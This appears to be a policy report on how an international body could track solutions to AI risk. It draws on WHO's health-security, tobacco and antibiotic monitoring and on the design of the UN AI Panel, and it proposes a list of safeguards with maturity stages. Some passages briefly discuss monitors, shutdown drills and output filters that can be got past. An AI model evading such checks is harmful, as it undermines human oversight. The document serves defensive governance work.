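comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate

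If US death rates, applied to a younger country's age groups, would produce 10,000 deaths and the country had 15,000, its ratio is 1.5, which means it did worse than the United States after accounting for age. The correlation between the GHS Index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths once age was taken into account.

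The 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues applied the corrections one at a time. With national income held constant, a 10% higher score was associated with 9% more reported deaths 300 days into each country's epidemic. The relationship disappeared once they added the estimated missing deaths. After they also adjusted for age, a 10% higher score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths, though the margin of error ranged from zero to almost 20%.

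These corrections are reasonable, but the result depends on which death estimates are used. The 2023 study used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which models the numbers for countries with poor records. When Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates by WHO or *The Economist*, they could no longer find the effect. They noted that those estimates rely more on reported deaths. Some of the co-authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and so were partly evaluating their own organisation's work.

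Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, also used the Seattle institute's estimates but found no such benefit. They looked separately at infections per person and deaths per infection in 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusting for age, income, season and several other factors. None of their 12 measures of preparedness, including the GHS Index and the JEE, had a meaningful association with either outcome. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. They calculated that, if that link is causal, raising people's trust in one another everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented about 40% of infections.

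The relationship between scores and deaths also varies by time and place. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and the UK the correlation between score and death rate went from 0.52 early in the pandemic to −0.55 by July 2021. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reported that higher scores strongly predicted fewer excess deaths in non-island countries and territories but had no meaningful relationship with deaths on islands, some of which had kept the virus out by closing their borders.

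The newest study probably offers the best explanation. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and GHS scores, so it did not rely on modelled deaths. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker among advanced economies alone and among emerging economies alone. Advanced economies averaged 58 on the index and emerging ones 47, so a high score may largely reflect wealth and working institutions. The sample leans towards richer countries, and splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a modest effect hard to detect.

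Still, the 2023 correlations fit the same pattern. The "risk environment" category, which includes political stability and infrastructure, had the strongest correlation with lower deaths (−0.59). The correlation was only −0.25 for the category on detecting epidemics and close to zero for the indicator on emergency response operations.

The early impression that preparation had made things worse came largely from poor data. No one has proven that a higher score means fewer deaths among otherwise similar countries, and a health minister would have little basis for predicting how many lives a ten-point increase would save.

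### How WHO grades tobacco policies

WHO comes closer to tracking solutions in its tobacco reports, because it grades specific policies. In 2007 WHO condensed the main ways of reducing demand for tobacco into a package called MPOWER. The letters stand for monitoring tobacco use, protecting people from smoke, offering help to quit, warning about the dangers, enforcing advertising bans and raising taxes.

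About every two years, WHO grades each country on each tobacco control measure by published criteria. The top grade, "best practice", generally depends on facts that an outsider can look up. For example, a country earns the top grade on tax when taxes make up at least 75% of the retail price of the best-selling brand of cigarettes. WHO then adds up the populations of the countries with the top grade.

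In its tenth report, WHO (2025) counted 6.1 billion people in countries with at least one measure at that level, and 40 countries with none. Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Türkiye had all six, and 155 countries had at least one, according to *Tobacco Control Efforts Protect 6.1 Billion People* from the news agency ENA. In 2007 only 44 countries had one, according to Global Issues' *Global Tobacco Control Efforts Protect up to 6.1 Billion People* (2025). One of these two accounts puts the number of people covered in those 44 countries at 1 billion, and the other puts it at 1.2 billion.

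Counting people can give a different impression from counting countries. About a third of countries (68) have best-practice bans on tobacco advertising, but those countries have only about a quarter of the world's people, according to *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people*, from WHO's regional office for the Americas (PAHO). The share of people living in countries with best-practice media campaigns rose from 19% to 36% between 2022 and 2025, although 110 countries had run no campaign since 2022. One country the size of India could account for the whole increase of about 1.4 billion people.

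The 6.1 billion figure also overstates how well people are protected. WHO counts a person as covered whether their country has one measure or six, and whether or not bar owners obey the smoking ban. To partly correct for this, WHO asks experts in each country to rate compliance with some of the laws. Countries have also adopted some measures much faster than others. PAHO reported that only three countries had raised tobacco taxes to the best-practice level since 2022, and that 134 had failed to make cigarettes less affordable.

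WHO can rely on such grades mainly because researchers had already shown that the policies reduce smoking. Bollyky and colleagues describe tobacco taxes and advertising bans as effective and cost-efficient in both poor and rich countries. A country's adoption of these policies is therefore a reasonable sign that smoking will later fall, and surveys can check whether it does. Hardly anyone has done the equivalent research on AI laws, so for now a best-practice grade for them would be partly a guess.

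### How WHO counts antibiotics in development

Bacteria evolve resistance to existing drugs, so doctors need a steady supply of new ones. WHO has reviewed that supply since 2017. Its reviewers start from a list of the most dangerous resistant bacteria. With help from companies and research funders, they search worldwide for candidate drugs that could treat serious infections caused by these bacteria. They also include drugs against two other bacteria that cause gut and stomach infections.

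WHO's *Analysis of antibacterial agents in clinical and preclinical development* (2025) records the stage of testing for each candidate drug in human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small number of people, Phase 2 looks for the right dose and signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 usually compares it with an existing treatment in many patients. The report counted 90 candidates as of 15 February 2025: 27 in Phase 1, 46 in or around Phase 2, 14 in or around Phase 3, and three awaiting a regulator's decision.

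The reviewers also judge a drug's novelty by four criteria: whether it belongs to a new chemical class, acts on a new target in the bacterium, works in a new way, and is free of known cross-resistance. Cross-resistance means that bacteria that survive an existing drug can also survive the new one, so the new drug adds little.

WHO's list of antibacterial drugs in development shrank from 97 candidates in 2023 to 90 in 2025. Four drugs were approved, ten dropped out and five entered human trials. Those changes alone would leave 88, so WHO presumably revised the list in other ways too. Three of the four approved drugs were conventional antibiotics, and none of those three met WHO's criteria for innovation.

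Only 15 of the 90 antibacterial candidates qualify as innovative, according to a WHO summary, and for 10 of those the data are too limited to rule out cross-resistance. The full review shows that the 15 come from a group of 27 conventional drugs that excludes tuberculosis candidates, another six of which had no known cross-resistance. Someone who read only the summary would wrongly conclude that none of the other 75 was innovative. A WHO announcement in March 2026 also misdescribed the 90 as being in "preclinical or clinical development", although the review had counted another 232 preclinical products separately, according to AMR Insights' *Antibacterial products in preclinical development for bacterial priority pathogens* (2025).

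Two of the reviewers' habits are worth copying. They say where evidence is missing. For 14 of the 27 conventional drugs, developers had not published enough to show whether the drug works against at least one of the listed bacteria. The reviewers also keep to a cut-off date, so when US regulators approved the antibiotic gepotidacin in March 2025, WHO reported the approval in a footnote and did not change the count. The count has limits, because a drug in Phase 3 can still fail and an approved drug may never reach patients in poor countries.

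### An independent monitor without inspectors

WHO and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB) in 2018 to judge whether the world as a whole is ready for health emergencies. Its members have included former politicians such as Kolinda Grabar-Kitarović, a former president of Croatia who has served as co-chair (Devex, *Mistrust curbs progress on pandemic preparedness, says monitoring body*). The Board cannot inspect laboratories or demand documents from governments. For GPMB's *A World on the Edge* (2026), analysts applied a fixed framework to existing databases, national reports and published studies, and classified trends as improving, worsening or unclear.

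A board like this can be blunter than WHO, which answers to its member governments. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concluded in May that the world was not safer from pandemics a decade after the Ebola epidemic. But because that conclusion is about the whole world, no particular government has to answer for it.

The Board also depends on the quality of its sources. The Independent Panel, a group of former leaders and experts who reviewed the response to COVID-19, surveyed pandemic monitoring in early 2026. Its *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk, Prevention, Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2026) counts the Board's work among the stronger examples, but describes monitoring overall as fragmented, underfunded and "largely self-reported or voluntary". In a later brief, the Independent Panel (2026) called for a system that holds governments accountable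 for outcomes more than for following procedures. The GPMB also called for independent monitoring of pandemic risk in its report, which suggests that its members consider the present arrangements, including their own, insufficient.

### What an AI monitor can borrow

WHO has struggled to keep its definitions stable. It revised its readiness forms after major epidemics, and Bishowkarma and colleagues could match only nine indicators across every edition of both forms between 2016 and 2023. A body tracking AI could at least ask a small core of questions in the same words every year, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release.

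Grades are most useful when an outsider can check each level. The rule that taxes must reach 75% of the price leaves less room for argument than a phrase such as "developed capacity". For an AI safeguard, one level might require that an outside team has attacked the product within the past six months and published the results. Safeguards could also be graded by maturity, in steps similar to the phases of drug testing.

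A monitor could also weight AI policies by the number of people they cover, so that a law in Brazil would count for more than one in Malta. This works for harms such as fraud, because a filter in a chatbot with a billion users protects more people than one in a chatbot with a thousand. But it works poorly for rare catastrophes, because if 99% of people use products that refuse to help make a pathogen, someone who wants that help will look for it in the products the other 1% use.

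The most tempting mistake is to score capacity instead of performance, because capacity is easier to look up. A company may have a large safety team and a detailed emergency plan and still need three days to switch off a dangerous model. A timed shutdown drill would reveal this delay even if the plan doesn't show it.

A monitor also needs to correct performance records for underreporting. The AI companies that search hardest for misuse will probably report the most incidents, just as countries with good laboratories reported more of their COVID-19 deaths. A ranking by raw incident counts would put those companies at the bottom and favor the ones that searched least. Before ranking companies, the monitor would need an independent estimate of how many incidents go unreported, comparable to the air measurements that revealed hidden CFC-11 emissions.

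## Choosing the mandate, the host and the timetable

The founders of a body to track solutions to AI risk have to decide what it covers, what it may ask for, who controls its text, where its staff sit and how often it reports. The UN General Assembly made some of these choices for the UN Panel in August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The four-page resolution leaves several questions open.

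The Assembly set the Panel's size at 40 members, who serve three-year terms. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Their job is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and may add thematic briefs when they see a need. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that the Assembly created in the same resolution.

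The Panel's tasks do not cover safeguards, laws or their effects. Its preliminary report surveyed governance instruments anyway, but the Panel could drop the subject next year without breaching its mandate. Founders who want monitoring should write it into the mandate, including a duty to repeat the same observations every year.

### Advanced AI or all AI

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University, describes a dilemma over how much the mandate should cover. A body that covers only the most advanced systems can work faster and in more technical depth. But many governments worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and without their support the findings may have no effect. A wider scope attracts those governments, but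 it slows the work and gives members more to disagree about.

The Safety Report has a narrow scope that leaves out tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms. Ireland's representative on its advisory panel recorded a dissent about the 2024 interim edition, calling its general tone "excessively negative". The UN gave its own AI panel a wide mandate, which Secretary-General Guterres described to the members at their first meeting as "intentionally broad" (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). Their preliminary report covers topics ranging from agriculture to child safety.

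A broad mandate is harder to sustain in monitoring than in assessment. Experts writing an assessment can cover a subject such as farming one year and skip it the next, but a monitoring body that did this would break its series of measurements. A new monitoring body should probably begin with the safeguards on the most capable general-purpose systems and the policies that apply to them, and leave wider subjects to occasional reports.

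The Assembly also limited the Panel to non-military AI. That presumably made agreement easier, but the boundary is hard to apply. In November 2026 Guterres warned the Security Council that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). If a developer supplied a defence ministry with a public chatbot's underlying model after removing a filter, the Panel would have no mandate to record the change.

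### Synthesis only, or a right to request data

Neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report's writers can require anyone to answer a question. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* allows the Safety Report's writers to use high-quality sources that have not been peer-reviewed. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the process had no mechanism for using confidential company data.

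Synthesis is cheap and quick, and governments accept it easily because it commits them to nothing. But it works badly where companies hold most of the evidence. Industry produced 51 of the most notable AI models of 2023 and universities 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website. The article also cites a review of major developers that found they publish almost nothing about the effects of their products.

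The UN's committee on atomic radiation, UNSCEAR, is a model for a role between synthesis and inspection. Governments supply it with data and comment on its drafts, but do not approve them. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI, since radiation science is fairly stable and only 31 countries sit on the committee. Those doubts concern the committee's political weight more than its right to request data. An AI body could have the right to send every leading developer the same questions each year and to name those that did not reply publicly. This would require a sentence in the founding text and no inspectors, though checking the answers would be a separate task.

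### Government approval or independent authors

Government delegates to the IPCC approve its summaries line by line. Governments also approve the summaries of IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, but usually scrutinise them in less detail.

UN Panel members don't answer to such a meeting. The secretariat doesn't direct their scientific work, and their findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The members do have to largely agree with each other, though no member has to endorse every point. Co-chair Maria Ressa said they had required a broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

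The Safety Report concentrates control further. When the British government set up the process, it gave full editorial control, and so final responsibility, to the chair, Yoshua Bengio. Representatives of the participating countries can comment on drafts and record dissent through an advisory panel. The writers must state where experts agree, explain where and why they disagree, and disclose contributors' interests. A chair with this much control can settle arguments quickly, but the report's reputation is then closely tied to the chair's.

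Before the Assembly settled the Panel's design, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would write the annual report and a separate advisory council, meant to bring in governments, would review it and add footnotes of dissent. The Assembly did not adopt the idea, but it would suit policy tracking particularly well. A government could dispute a finding about its own law in a footnote, and readers would still see the finding.

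### One report or two, and who should host them

Pouget and colleagues argued that no single body could be fast, rigorous and acceptable to every government. They wanted the UN to produce a broad report over several years, with governments closely involved, as in the IPCC. A separate organisation would publish an annual report by independent scientists on the risks of advanced AI. The UN could draw on the annual report's technical depth and give it political weight, but neither report would have to wait for the other.

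They compared three possible hosts for the annual report. Their grades were first impressions, meant only to rank the candidates against one another.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness to political disputes | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

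The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies around the world. Its weakness is funding, which donors often provide one project at a time.

None of the three has taken over the Safety Report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition, published in February 2026, still lists the UK AI Security Institute as the secretariat. Pouget and colleagues had recommended keeping the British arrangement only until a permanent host was ready.

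The UN did almost the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues advised. Its Panel is broad, but it reports every year and governments do not help write the text. They had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. So there are now two annual reports by independent scientists. An obvious objection to the argument for two reports is that they duplicate effort.

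Two bodies could still usefully divide the work of tracking solutions. The Safety Report draws on more expertise in safeguards for advanced models, while the UN Panel's members come from many more of the countries whose laws a tracker would have to follow. The two bodies would need common definitions.

### The dispute about independence

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, described the bargaining over the Panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States.

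Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself, because UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to spread the work among agencies. The head of that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO.

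The resolution contains no rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on them. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel's report still explained none of this. They also criticised the Panel for relying on evidence from developers while warning against developers' self-assessments.

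The Panel can answer part of this criticism. Members must disclose their interests, and they have promised not to take instructions from any government. But the report does not include their individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish these and to set up a committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. They stressed that they had found no evidence of capture, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, had sat on the advisory body that recommended creating the Panel.

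Funding raises a similar problem. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. The Panel named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its donors, without giving amounts. A monitoring body could reduce any one donor's influence by pooling contributions, as Tucker and colleagues proposed.

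The Panel also listed 21 people in its secretariat. Nine are rapporteurs from UN bodies, and three help with editing and drafting. Those three report to the Panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration, which gives Panel members some control over the text.

A secretariat of this size can support an annual review of research, but it would struggle to maintain dozens of indicators too. Monitoring needs people who remember how they scored a safeguard two years ago and why. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argued in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that progress in estimating risks would depend partly on institutions able to maintain and update the models used. Founders should therefore secure several years of core funding before promising to track indicators over the long term.

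### The American vote against the Panel

The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, but six months later the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the AI panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. WTOP's *UN approves 40 member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

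The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". In the US view, the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The direct reply to the American concern is that the Panel has no power to set rules or enforce standards. Uruguay, speaking for the developing countries' bloc, added that these countries deserve a fair part in shaping how the world governs AI. The Panel's lack of these powers does not remove the American concern entirely, because its findings could still lead to rules. Guterres has since said that countries should use the Panel and the Dialogue to agree on common baselines for advanced AI.

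The opposition matters because the United States has about three quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, by the Panel's figures. Two Americans sit on the Panel, but it can't count on help from their government. A tracker could follow American laws without that help, because they are public. It would have more trouble obtaining unpublished safeguard tests from American public institutes.

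### Whether an "IPCC for AI" would entrench one view

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, published after the 2023 Bletchley summit, opposed creating such a panel at all. It repeated criticisms that the IPCC is too pessimistic, that scientists there feel pressure to conform, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. It argued that an AI panel might make the same mistakes and give them official authority.

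Critics with quite different politics have raised a related concern. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice, however neutral the evidence. McNeil thinks the UN takes the worldwide spread of AI for granted, and so risks deepening countries' dependence on a few large companies. Tucker and colleagues asked why the Panel gave so much space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk, and noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of its best-known members.

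Supporters can point to the UN's selection process, which drew more than 2,600 applicants from over 140 countries. The limit of two members per nationality also prevents any government from packing the Panel with its own citizens. The members could still share a narrow range of opinion, since the Secretary-General drew up the list and the Assembly voted on it as a whole. The complaint about pessimism is also less settled than the institute implied. Pouget and colleagues mention that other critics have accused the IPCC of being too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

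A better safeguard is to publish disagreements. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to present competing scientific positions, the basis for each, and the strength of the evidence. Requiring broad consensus for every finding could remove a dispute between two well-supported positions from the text. The objection also applies less to a record of facts than to a forecast. Experts with opposite views about the future of AI can still agree on whether a law is in force or an attack got past a filter. They will disagree more about which laws and filters deserve tracking, so the body should publish its reasons for choosing them.

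### How often to report

AI developers change their systems much faster than UN committees usually work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported in November that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth over any period follows from a simple formula:

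growth = 2^(months in the period ÷ months per doubling)

At one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that AI systems can manage would double about 3.3 times a year, a roughly tenfold increase (2^3.3 ≈ 10). If systems could manage one-day tasks at the start of the year, they would manage ten-day tasks by the end. The table also shows growth at seven months per doubling, the upper end of the range that the UN Panel cited in July 2026.

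| Time between reports | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 3 years | about 1,000 times | 35 times |

A test of how well monitors supervise an AI agent for an hour provides little evidence about an agent that works alone for ten hours. Still, the time-horizon figures are not a forecast of harm. A tenfold longer time horizon does not mean that safeguards fail ten times as often, and the trend may slow.

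Reports are also out of date by the time they appear. The UN Panel first met in March 2026, published a report in July, and will publish its next in May 2027. By then, evidence from the first meeting will be 14 months old, which is enough time for a fifteenfold increase at METR's rate. The Panel's range of four to seven months per doubling was out of date by November.

Policies can change quickly too. According to Tucker and colleagues, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide in June 2026, then reversed the decision after 18 days. Someone who checked only in May and August would have seen no change.

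The body could publish a full report each year and a short update six months later, with the update covering only a few indicators of how well safeguards perform. Most laws change slowly enough to be covered only in the annual report. The body would also publish a brief after a serious incident in which safeguards failed, after a method of defeating a widely used safeguard became public, or after a major rule was suddenly adopted or withdrawn. It should fix this list of events in advance, because critics could otherwise accuse it of timing its briefs for political effect.

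The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has shown that a quick response is possible. It released an "advance unedited version" of its brief on the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach on 21 September 2026, the same summer as the incident. However, thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, as the Council on Foreign Relations article points out. The Oxford proposal addresses this by having half-yearly and special reports published first as preliminary drafts. A monitoring body could likewise mark its interim scores as provisional and confirm or correct them in the next annual report.

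Founders also have to allow enough time for a series of reports to become useful. During its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel on its present terms. By then the Panel will have published one preliminary report and one full report, so any trend line will have at most two points. A review that early can show whether the Panel works competently, but it can hardly show whether the Panel's monitoring has detected any change.

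### The calls for oversight in late 2026

Several governments and the UN's leadership now want more than reports. In September 2026, more than 20 countries signed an open letter asking UN members to "explore creating an international institution" to govern AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. At the UN General Assembly that month, President Donald Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI.

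In November, Guterres asked for a risk management framework within a year and suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), published in The Express Tribune. He was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where he also asked countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

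A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

Common tests and incident disclosure would give a tracking body much better data. Governments could assign verification to a separate organisation, so that companies stay willing to cooperate with the tracking body, and require that organisation to share its results with the tracking body. Guterres's deadline falls in November 2027, during the Assembly session that may review the Panel, so governments could settle the two mandates together.

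## Drawing up the list of measures

A body that tracks solutions needs a list of measures that its staff can observe in the same way every year. "Safety culture" would be a bad entry, because two observers could visit the same company and disagree about whether it had one. "Output filters that block help with biological weapons" is better, because an observer can check whether a product has them and try to get past them. Several groups have sorted AI safety measures into categories, but none did so to track the same measures from year to year.

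### What the existing classifications cover

The Safety Report sorts safeguards by when they act. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* used three stages: training, deployment in a product, and monitoring after deployment. It named societal resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) as a last layer but did not cover it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists 17 safeguards, with a short note on what each does well and where it fails. Six make the model safer, seven monitor or control it in use, and four, such as watermarks, help researchers trace models and the content they produce.

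The 2026 edition also covers resilience measures, such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups. Because the list is based on published research, it is strongest on methods that researchers study and doesn't show which developers use each one. The scope has changed since the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which left out political, legal and social measures.

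Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, started from 13 frameworks that governments, standards bodies and research groups had published since 2023. They extracted 831 measures and tried sorting them in five ways: by stage of risk management, by stage in an AI system's life, by who acts, by risk, and by whether the measure changes the technology or people's behaviour. A mixture of the second and the last fitted best. After three rounds of revision they had four categories and 23 subcategories:

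| Category | Measures |
|---|---|
| Operational processes, such as testing | 295 |
| Governance and oversight | 248 |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 |
| Technical and security | 101 |
| Not classified | 16 |

These counts partly reflect how finely each framework divides its advice. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 373 of the 831 measures. Saeri and colleagues did not rate how well any measure works, and a list of proposals can't show whether anyone has carried them out. For example, one of their 13 sources was SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed.

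*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) makes a similar criticism and extends the classification with measures that people took in real AI incidents. This ties the list more closely to practice, but it adds nothing on harms that have not happened yet, such as an AI-assisted pandemic.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. For the first edition, Song, Xue and colleagues combined the Safety Report with other research agendas and revised the draft with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They left out policy research. A tracker based on a list of research priorities could also lose a safeguard that worked perfectly, because researchers would have nothing left to solve.

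The Safety Report's stages are probably the best main classification for safeguards, because an observer can usually tell when a safeguard acts. For policy responses, a tracker could start from the larger collection described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). It contains over 1,000 governance documents, which researchers labelled by risk, responsible actor, stage in the AI life cycle and legislative status, among other things.

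### How finely to divide the list

The Safety Report has a single entry for content filters, which covers both filters against scam emails and filters against bioweapons. A minister would learn very little from one grade for the whole entry. But 831 entries would be too many. If reviewing an entry takes three working days a year, 831 entries would need about 11 full-time reviewers, while 50 would need less than one.

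A sensible rule is to split an entry only when its versions could differ in effectiveness or fail for different reasons. Filters against biological misuse would then be one entry, and each company's version would be an observation within it.

Longer lists are possible with enough staff and money. The International Energy Agency (IEA) maintains a free database of clean energy technologies. It covered over 400 of them at its launch in 2020, according to EESI's *A look at the status of five energy storage technologies*, and now covers more than 600, according to the IEA's *ETP Clean Energy Technology Guide*. IEA staff review the technologies every year and record changes in their maturity. Their task is easier in one respect, because people don't try to defeat clean energy technologies as they do some AI safeguards.

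### Linking each measure to a risk

Saeri and colleagues used 13 frameworks. Seven stated which risks their measures address, two only implied it, and four did neither. Saeri and colleagues call mapping measures to risks a critical next step.

The list of risks has to be short too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) counts over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, and pairing them with only 50 measures would give over 80,000 pairs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses a much more practical seven headings: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. However, agents and open-weight models are kinds of AI system rather than kinds of harm, so an open-weight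 model that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under two headings. A tracker should record the harm and the kind of system separately.

For each link between a measure and a risk, the body should also explain how the measure is supposed to reduce the risk, so that testers know what would count as a failure. It should then rate maturity for each link rather than once for each measure. For example, a filter may reliably block instructions for growing a pathogen but let through code for a cyberattack, because that code resembles what security engineers request to test their own systems.

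General measures such as incident reporting help with almost every risk. They need a separate part of the list, because if the tracker linked them to all risks, no risk would look neglected.

### How measures enter and leave

New entries can come from research, company documents, laws and incident reports. Before adding one, staff should be able to name the risk it addresses, the kind of organisation that has to act, and something an outsider could observe if it did. The 16 items that Saeri and colleagues could not classify include "safety culture" and "avoiding hype", and both would fail the last test.

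AI could help search for measures. When Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract them, the models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures. Newer models are more capable, but a person should still compare each new entry with its source.

Staff should keep measures that fail or fall out of use on the list and mark them as inactive, with the date and the reason, much as WHO reports how many antibiotics have dropped out of development. Deleting them would distort the figures. If the list has 50 measures, 20 of them in products, deleting ten abandoned laboratory methods would raise the share in products from 40% to 50%, even though no more measures are in products than before.

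### Keeping old years comparable

Categories will change, often for good reasons. The 2025 Singapore Consensus listed monitoring how AI models and their output spread through society under "control". A year later, Bengio and colleagues moved this monitoring to a new fourth area, societal resilience, which they added because incidents of misuse and malfunction were increasing. A count of the topics under "control" in both editions would show a drop caused only by this reclassification.

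The tracker can avoid this by giving every measure a permanent number and treating its category as a label that may change. When the categories change, staff should relabel the old records and publish at least one year's totals under both systems, as UNEP did when it changed its benchmark for 1.5°C. If they split an entry in two and the old evidence does not distinguish between the new entries, they should keep the data for earlier years combined.

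Numbering the categories themselves is less reliable. Song and colleagues explain that an external filter against bioweapons questions can belong to either development or control, depending on whether "the system" includes the filter. But the area numbers they give for this example refer to development and risk assessment, presumably by mistake.

### Five stages of maturity

NASA introduced a scale of nine technology readiness levels, from observing basic principles to a system proven in operation. *RAIL* (2026), a paper on automatically rating AI readiness, reports that a later version for machine learning has ten levels, lets a technology move back down, and requires experts from several disciplines to review its progress. The option to move down is more necessary for safeguards than for most technologies.

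No common scale exists for AI safeguards. The second Key Update concluded that shared ways of assessing their maturity are limited. Five stages would probably be enough to start with:

| Stage | Evidence that moves a measure up to this stage | Evidence that moves it back down |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A public description of how it would reduce a named risk | Proof that it cannot work, which makes the entry inactive |
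| Laboratory result | A published test in which it reduced the harmful behaviour | An error in the test, or failed attempts to repeat it |
| Independent replication | A similar result, on other models and under attack, from a team with no stake in the measure | A cheap, repeatable attack that defeats it and that nobody has fixed |
| Use in a product | Confirmation that at least one developer runs it for ordinary users | Developers remove it or switch it off |
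| Evidence of effect in use | Data from real use showing less harm than without it | Newer data showing that the effect has faded |

A measure gets the highest stage it has reached without skipping one. Developers often put a safeguard into a product before outsiders have tested it. Such a safeguard would stay at "laboratory result", with a note that it is already in use. Otherwise, a company could raise the safeguard's grade just by switching it on. If a measure later fails at an early stage, it loses that stage and all those above it.

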